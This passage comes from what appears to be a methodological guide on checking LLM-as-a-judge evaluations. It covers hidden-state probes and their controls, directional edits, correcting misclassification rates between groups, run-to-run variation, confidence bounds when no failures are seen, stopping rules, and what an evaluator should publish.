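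Haldar and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in an appendix by fitting a model to the judge's five rating probabilities, using the same 1,280 expert-labelled summaries as for the probe. Gemma's agreement on fluency rose from −0.419 to 0.380, which closed about four fifths of the 1.00 gap between the original score and the probe without using hidden states. For Qwen 3.5, the same procedure raised agreement from −0.106 to 0.392.

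The remaining 0.2 could still come from the hidden states, but this is uncertain because the researchers split the summaries at random. Nearly every article and all 16 systems probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Which system wrote a summary explains up to 31% of the variance in expert ratings, so a probe could have learned to recognize the better systems by their style.

Haldar and colleagues argue against this partly on the grounds that 13 surface features couldn't predict the ratings. But for fluency, that baseline gave every test summary the same rating, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better classifier could learn from style. They also point out that features chosen for one criterion predicted it better than features pooled from all four. This isn't conclusive either, since some systems may write summaries that are fluent but irrelevant. Keeping all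 of each system's summaries in either the training set or the test set would answer the question.

The features that separate good summaries from bad ones offer no obvious help. The researchers found them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features. Of the 140 they found in Gemma, 113 had published descriptions. The largest recognizable groups concerned numbers and computer code, and few descriptions clearly referred to writing quality. This may be because the readout position comes just before a digit, or because the automatic descriptions are poor.

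### Hidden assessment or learned labels?

A probe can be more accurate than the judge's verdict for two reasons. The judge may form a sound assessment that the output step distorts. Or the hidden state may contain many facts about the text, which the probe has learned from human labels to combine in a way the judge never does. Both explanations can be partly true of the same judge, but they lead to different predictions.

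If the output step distorts a sound assessment, removing the distortion should improve the verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram found and removed a direction in each judge's hidden states that carried length bias. Their measure of the bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with human labels didn't change. So either the judges had no better assessment for the length bias to distort, or they still couldn't express it once the bias was removed.

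A probe that reads a general assessment of quality should also work on other benchmarks. Probes trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2, with accuracy 0.29 lower. Probes from other benchmarks beat the verdict on only one benchmark in eight, although a version trained on pooled data gained 0.03 on datasets it hadn't seen. This poor transfer fits the second explanation better, since we wouldn't expect a probe that has learned one benchmark's labels to work elsewhere.

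Fine-tuning the judges on labels from the adversarial LLMBar pairs also helped. With 256 labels, the average accuracy of four judges rose from 0.437 to 0.881, compared with 0.774 for a probe. The labels evidently contain a pattern that is easy to learn on this benchmark. The fine-tuned judges may have learned to express an assessment they already had, or they may have learned that shorter answers win.

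Readings that don't learn from human labels are more informative here. *Judge Circuits* trains one such reading, a single direction in one attention head, to reproduce the model's own ratings. Its rank correlation with human labels was higher than the expected score's in only two of 15 comparisons, both for Llama 3.1 8B. That is partly to be expected, because it was trained to match the judge's output. But even a probe trained on human labels beat the expected score in only five of the 15. On these tasks, the expected score already captured most of what the probes could.

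The best evidence for a hidden assessment is the probe performance that remains after the controls. On LLMBar, the probe still reached 0.686 without the measured surface features, and on SummEval it still led the judge's output by 0.2 after the researchers fitted that output to the same labels. Probes trained on the other 49 judges also improved on an unseen judge's LLMBar verdicts by 0.08 on average, though they slightly lowered agreement on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. None of these results shows that the judge uses what the probes read, and I think the probes' learning from labels explains more of the published gaps than hidden assessments do.

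Asking the judge a new question can provide better evidence than a probe. When Xu's judges overrode conflicting evidence, two of them could usually identify the conflict in a separate call. They produced those answers themselves, without learning from any labels, so they were at least able to find the conflict.

### Edit only what the probe reads

To test use, the evaluator can patch the probe's direction and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. Let $\hat{w}$ be the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and take the hidden states for a false answer and an honest one from the same layer and position. The edited state is

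$$h' = h_{\text{honest}} + \left(\hat{w} \cdot h_{\text{false}} - \hat{w} \cdot h_{\text{honest}}\right) \hat{w}$$

The probe gives $h'$ the same score as the false answer's state, but $h'$ still matches the honest answer's state in every direction perpendicular to $\hat{w}$. The evaluator runs the remaining layers on $h'$ and checks whether P(Yes) rises.

The evaluator has to start with conversations that the judge gets right. On the disputed ones, such as the answer about the inspection, the judge outputs "No" for both the misleading version and the honest one, so there is no difference in verdict to transfer. If the edit works on flat lies, the evaluator can then remove the direction by setting $\hat{w} \cdot h$ to its average value in every conversation, and check whether the judge still distinguishes lies from honest answers.

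Both edits need to be compared with edits of the same size in random directions. In *Judge Circuits*, random edits to Gemma 3 12B lowered the average rating in all 20 runs, so a change in the verdict alone doesn't show that a direction affects the verdict more than a random one would.

| Result | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|
| Neither edit affects the verdict more than random edits do | The hidden state predicts the lawyers' labels, with no evidence that the judge uses this direction |
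| Copying the direction moves the verdict, but removing it changes little | The direction can influence the verdict, but the judge can manage without it |
| Both edits work on flat lies | The judge uses this information to recognize flat lies |
| Both edits work, and the misleading answers have values as high as the lies do | Later layers probably fail to act on information that they use elsewhere |

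The last result would be strong evidence that the judge forms a sound assessment of misleading answers that its output doesn't reflect. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may also carry the same information in another direction or at another position.

None of the three studies ran this test on a probe for human labels. Haldar and colleagues made no interventions. *Judge Circuits* came closest by exchanging the one trained direction in a single attention head of Gemma 3 12B. This changed the average rating by 0.42 points on one task and 0.49 on another, while exchanging random directions changed it by less than 0.01. But the trained direction came from the model's own ratings, so the result shows what the ratings depend on but not whether the model had a better assessment than the one it gave.

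## Decide whether the reading is good enough for its use

Few readings will pass every check, but a flaw that invalidates one conclusion may not affect another. For example, a fault that raises every P(Yes) by the same amount inflates the share of conversations above 0.5 but does not change their ranking.

A judge's overall agreement with people can also be a poor guide to how well it performs in a particular use. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a moderate overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. When it picked the best response to each prompt, it captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, because much of the overall correlation came from differences between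 prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

### Equal and unequal error

When the evaluator compares two groups, it matters most whether the readout makes the same errors in both. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification *non-differential* if it is equally likely in the groups compared and *differential* if it isn't.

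Suppose one judge assesses two dealers' chatbots, A and B, and each deceives buyers in 10% of conversations. The judge begins with a verdict token on 95% of A's conversations but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's rambling answers prompt it to start with a comment. Assume that:

- the verdict is always right when the judge begins with a verdict token;
- the forced read returns Yes half the time when it doesn't, for both chatbots;
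- within each chatbot's conversations, compliance doesn't depend on whether the answer is deceptive.

The observed rates are then

$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.12, \qquad \text{B: } 0.60 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.26$$

B looks more than twice as deceptive as A, but the entire 14-percentage-point difference comes from the readout. Collecting more conversations would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

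If both chatbots deceive at a rate $d$ and non-compliant reads return Yes at a rate $y$, the false difference is

$$(c_A - c_B)(y - d)$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the compliance rates. If $y$ were 0.9, the difference would be 28 points, and if it were 0.1, there would be none. The false difference can never exceed the gap in compliance, so a gap of one point can't explain an effect of ten. This limit fails if non-compliant reads lean towards Yes for one chatbot and No for the other. Large gaps in compliance do occur, since Qwen3 8B's rate was 0.51 on one benchmark and 1.00 on another.

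Error usually does less damage when it affects both chatbots equally. If compliance were 60% for both, and A deceived in 10% of conversations and B in 30%, the observed rates would be 26% and 38%. The readout would shrink the real difference from 20 points to 12, but B would still score as more deceptive. The evaluator could use this reading to rank the chatbots but not to report how often either one deceives.

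### Correcting the rates

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, a standard formula recovers the true rate. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of deceptive answers that the reading marks Yes, and *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of honest answers that it marks No. (This sensitivity is different from $R$, which measures responses to edits.) An observed rate $p$ mixes correct and false Yes verdicts, and solving for the true rate $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

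$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad \hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$, which the evaluator has to estimate from human labels.

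For the two chatbots, suppose the evaluator has 1,000 readings each and human labels for 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers from each. The approximate 95% margins are in percentage points:

| Chatbot | Observed rate | Sensitivity and specificity | $J$ | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% ± 2 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 10% ± 4 |
| B | 26% ± 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 10% ± 13 |

The correction removes the false difference, but B's corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 23%. If people labelled 200 random conversations from B instead, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate after correction than the same number of human labels alone. The correction is more useful when the evaluator can reuse the labels for many later batches. It stays unbiased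 if the share of deceptive answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't.

A small $J$ makes the correction useless. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average $J$ was 0.41 for preferences between answers but 0.05 for the correctness of code. At 0.05, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if it uses one estimate of the judge's errors for both groups. Pooling the labels for A and B gives a sensitivity and a specificity that are both about 0.89. The corrected rates are then 1% and 19%, so the false difference grows from 14 points to 18.

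Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers ($J$ of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's):

| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
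| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Prediction-powered inference starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it, giving the verdicts less weight if the judge is poor. It got the direction of the difference between the models right but missed its true value. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the gap between the two values, and weakening the claim if $J$ is low or the gap is large.

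Separate error rates for each group don't help if the judge's errors also vary within a group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that both rates are constant across the pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation. An evaluator who writes extra deceptive answers to get enough labels takes a similar risk, because the judge may detect scripted lies more easily than a chatbot's own lies.

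### A judge that counted reports as errors

In a multi-agent study from June 2026, the judge's error may have varied with the experimental condition. Teams of three language model agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge flagged statements that contradicted the facts of the trip. The flagged share, which the study called a hallucination rate, was 0.492 without messages and 0.658 with them. The study concluded that wrong beliefs spread through the team.

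Rodrigues (2026) withdraws that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. If a planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task calls for Barcelona, a judge told to flag every incompatible statement will flag the mention of Lisbon, even though the planner doesn't believe Lisbon is the right destination. Agents can report a teammate's mistake only if they have seen it, so sharing messages raises the score even if no agent adopts the mistake.

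The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues could not re-score them. The new analysis uses 1,832 outputs from a later version of the experiment, in which the rate had risen from 0.289 to 0.554. Three judges from different companies decided whether each output stated a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else. For the main comparison, with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, sharing messages had these effects:

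| What counts as an error | Change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge's flags | +0.265 | 0.225 to 0.305 |
| Any mention of a wrong value, new judges | +0.200 | 0.152 to 0.247 |
| Wrong values stated as the agent's own, new judges | −0.021 | −0.046 to +0.004 |

Separating statements from reports eliminated the whole increase. Of the 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it. The teammates wrote five of every eight judged outputs, and the wrong booking affected two of the six facts (destination and airport). Reports alone could therefore add up to $\frac{5}{8} \times \frac{2}{6} = 0.208$ to the rate, and they added 0.204.

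No check of tokens or verdict mass would have found this error, because the judge was following its instructions, but the instructions were for a different question from the one in the study's conclusion.

The new result is limited too, because it rests on ten trials with shared messages and no person has checked the labels yet. In November, Rodrigues ran 40 more trials per condition with two Claude judges. The change in asserted errors was −0.051 if both judges had to agree and +0.016 if one was enough. It is therefore unclear whether sharing messages slightly raises or lowers asserted errors, but neither figure is close to the original +0.265.

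The November runs also included a readout failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached its token limit before finishing its labels, and the analysis counted every missing label as "no error". Under the original prompt, 37 of 648 replies had missing labels and the change in mentions was +0.129. Under one rewording, 296 replies had missing labels and the change was −0.150. This is another reason to count missing verdicts separately.

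### Variation when nothing has changed

Some verdicts change between identical runs, and whether this matters also depends on the use. In Ayyagari's repeated runs on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models with a fixed baseline. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on 4.9% of the comparisons. All of these differences came from 12.5% of the comparisons, where two runs differed about 40% of the time.

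These changes almost cancelled out in the totals. No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and the top five models were the same in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a less stable judge, and its top three differed between runs in at least 51% of pairs.

Even with Gemini, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. The number was still six after Ayyagari removed the judge's variation from the calculation, because most of the uncertainty came from the limited set of prompts. To separate two close models, an evaluator should therefore add prompts before adding runs. More prompts don't help with a verdict on a single conversation, which needs repeated runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and judges from at least two model families.

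### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose the evaluator checks 300 conversations and finds no disagreement between the forced read and the written verdict. If the true rate of disagreement is $r$, the chance of finding none is $(1 - r)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%, so the evaluator can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, zero events in $n$ independent items rule out rates above about $3/n$. (The 1.3% given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B's reversals is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

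*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the same rule and advises asking how thorough the search for harms was. If a judge that catches one deceptive answer in five finds none in 300 answers, the upper limit on the true rate is about 5% instead of 1%. Without human labels, the share the judge catches is unknown. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% therefore sets no limit on the true rate.

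One run per item is also weak evidence of which items can fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a Qwen model gave no unsafe response to 4,923 prompts in five attempts each. With 150 attempts each, 790 of those prompts (16%) produced at least one unsafe response. The overall share of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, so five attempts were enough to estimate that share but missed these 790 prompts.

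The rule also assumes independent items. If the 300 conversations come from 20 repair records, with 15 conversations each, a fault caused by one record's layout could affect all 15. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model evaluation:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of items per source, and $\rho$ measures how alike results from the same source are. With $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 5.2, so 300 conversations are equivalent to about 58 independent ones and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If $\rho$ were 1, they would be equivalent to 20, and the limit would be 14%. We can't estimate $\rho$ from a sample with no failures, because the results don't vary. Using more repair records is safer than guessing $\rho$.

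When there are some failures, a clustered standard error accounts for the sources. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for questions about a shared passage. With $s_i$ as the score of item $i$ and $\bar{s}$ as the average over all $n$ items, it is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{sources}} \Big(\sum_{i \in \text{source}} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each source before squaring, so deviations in the same direction widen the interval. A common minimum is about 50 sources, and with fewer the interval tends to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model of the clusters for small evaluations.

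### Set stopping rules before seeing the results

A threshold set in advance helps only if the evaluator follows it. The plan for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) was to stop unless 95% of its reference answers were correct. Of the 40 answers checked, 23 (57%) were correct. The study went ahead anyway, but it openly reported the failure and added an analysis without the affected cases.

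Other rules did change what a study could claim. Ayyagari's software aborted if more than 1% of a run's verdicts were unreadable. Rodrigues planned to describe results without testing them if more than 10% of the agents' replies hit the token limit. In one experiment, 304 of the 720 replies with shared messages hit the limit, as did one of the 720 without. Rodrigues applied the rule, then repeated the experiment with a higher limit that no reply reached.

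This table orders the checks roughly by how much effort they take. The cut-offs are starting points that no study has tested, and the evaluator should adapt them to the smallest effect that would matter.

| Check | Stop if | Restrict if | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the token at the readout position | Unexpected tokens appear without a known cause | Only overlong items are affected: leave them unscored and count them | Fix the template, padding or truncation |
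| Score items alone and in padded batches | Clear verdicts change | Only close verdicts change: treat them as undecided | Fix the padding or raise numerical precision |
| Measure verdict mass and compliance in each group | Most items have a verdict mass below 0.9 | The gap in compliance exceeds the smallest effect that matters: don't compare groups | Add missing tokens, or use written verdicts |
| Score everything twice | The main result changes direction | Single verdicts change but averages don't: report only averages | Average five or more runs |
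| Compare with written verdicts on 300 items | Disagreements could account for the main result | Errors are similar in every group: rank the groups, but don't report rates | Use written verdicts for all items |
| Edit the format, then the content | Both kinds of edit change verdicts equally often | The judge misses one kind of deception: make no claims about it | Reword the question and retest on new items |
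| Collect human labels in each group | The interval for $J$ includes zero in any group | $J$ differs between groups: correct each one separately | Change the judge, or rely on human labels |
| Run the controls on a probe | A surface baseline does as well | The probe fails on new formats: use it only on familiar ones | Retrain with every label in every format |

An evaluator who needs only a list of conversations for human review can often stop after comparing the scores with the judge's written verdicts. Publishing a claim that one company's chatbot deceives more than another's requires human labels for conversations from both chatbots.

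### The record to publish

Other researchers can find a readout error only if the evaluator publishes enough to reconstruct the reading:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rendered prompt | The full text after the chat template, with line breaks and trailing spaces visible |
| Token IDs | The final input for every item, after truncation and padding |
| Position | The readout position for every item, and the token there |
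| Verdict tokens | The IDs counted for each answer, and how the program combined their probabilities |
| Verdict mass | The value beside every score, and its distribution in each group |
| Compliance rate | The rate in each group, with the number of items |
| Written replies | The complete text, including unreadable replies, and the verdict from every run |
| Software versions | The model, tokenizer, template, libraries, numerical precision, batch size, token limit, provider and dates |
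| Checks not run | Each omitted check, and the claim it would have supported |

The complete replies matter because a later reader may want to use them to answer a different question, which Rodrigues could not do with the June runs. Ayyagari notes that a provider can change how it serves a model without changing the version name, so the dates matter too.

The last entry should be specific enough for a reader to act on. For the two chatbots, a useful entry would be "Nobody labelled chatbot B's conversations, so we don't know whether the judge makes the same errors on B as on A." An entry such as "We did not validate the judge on all data" would be too vague.
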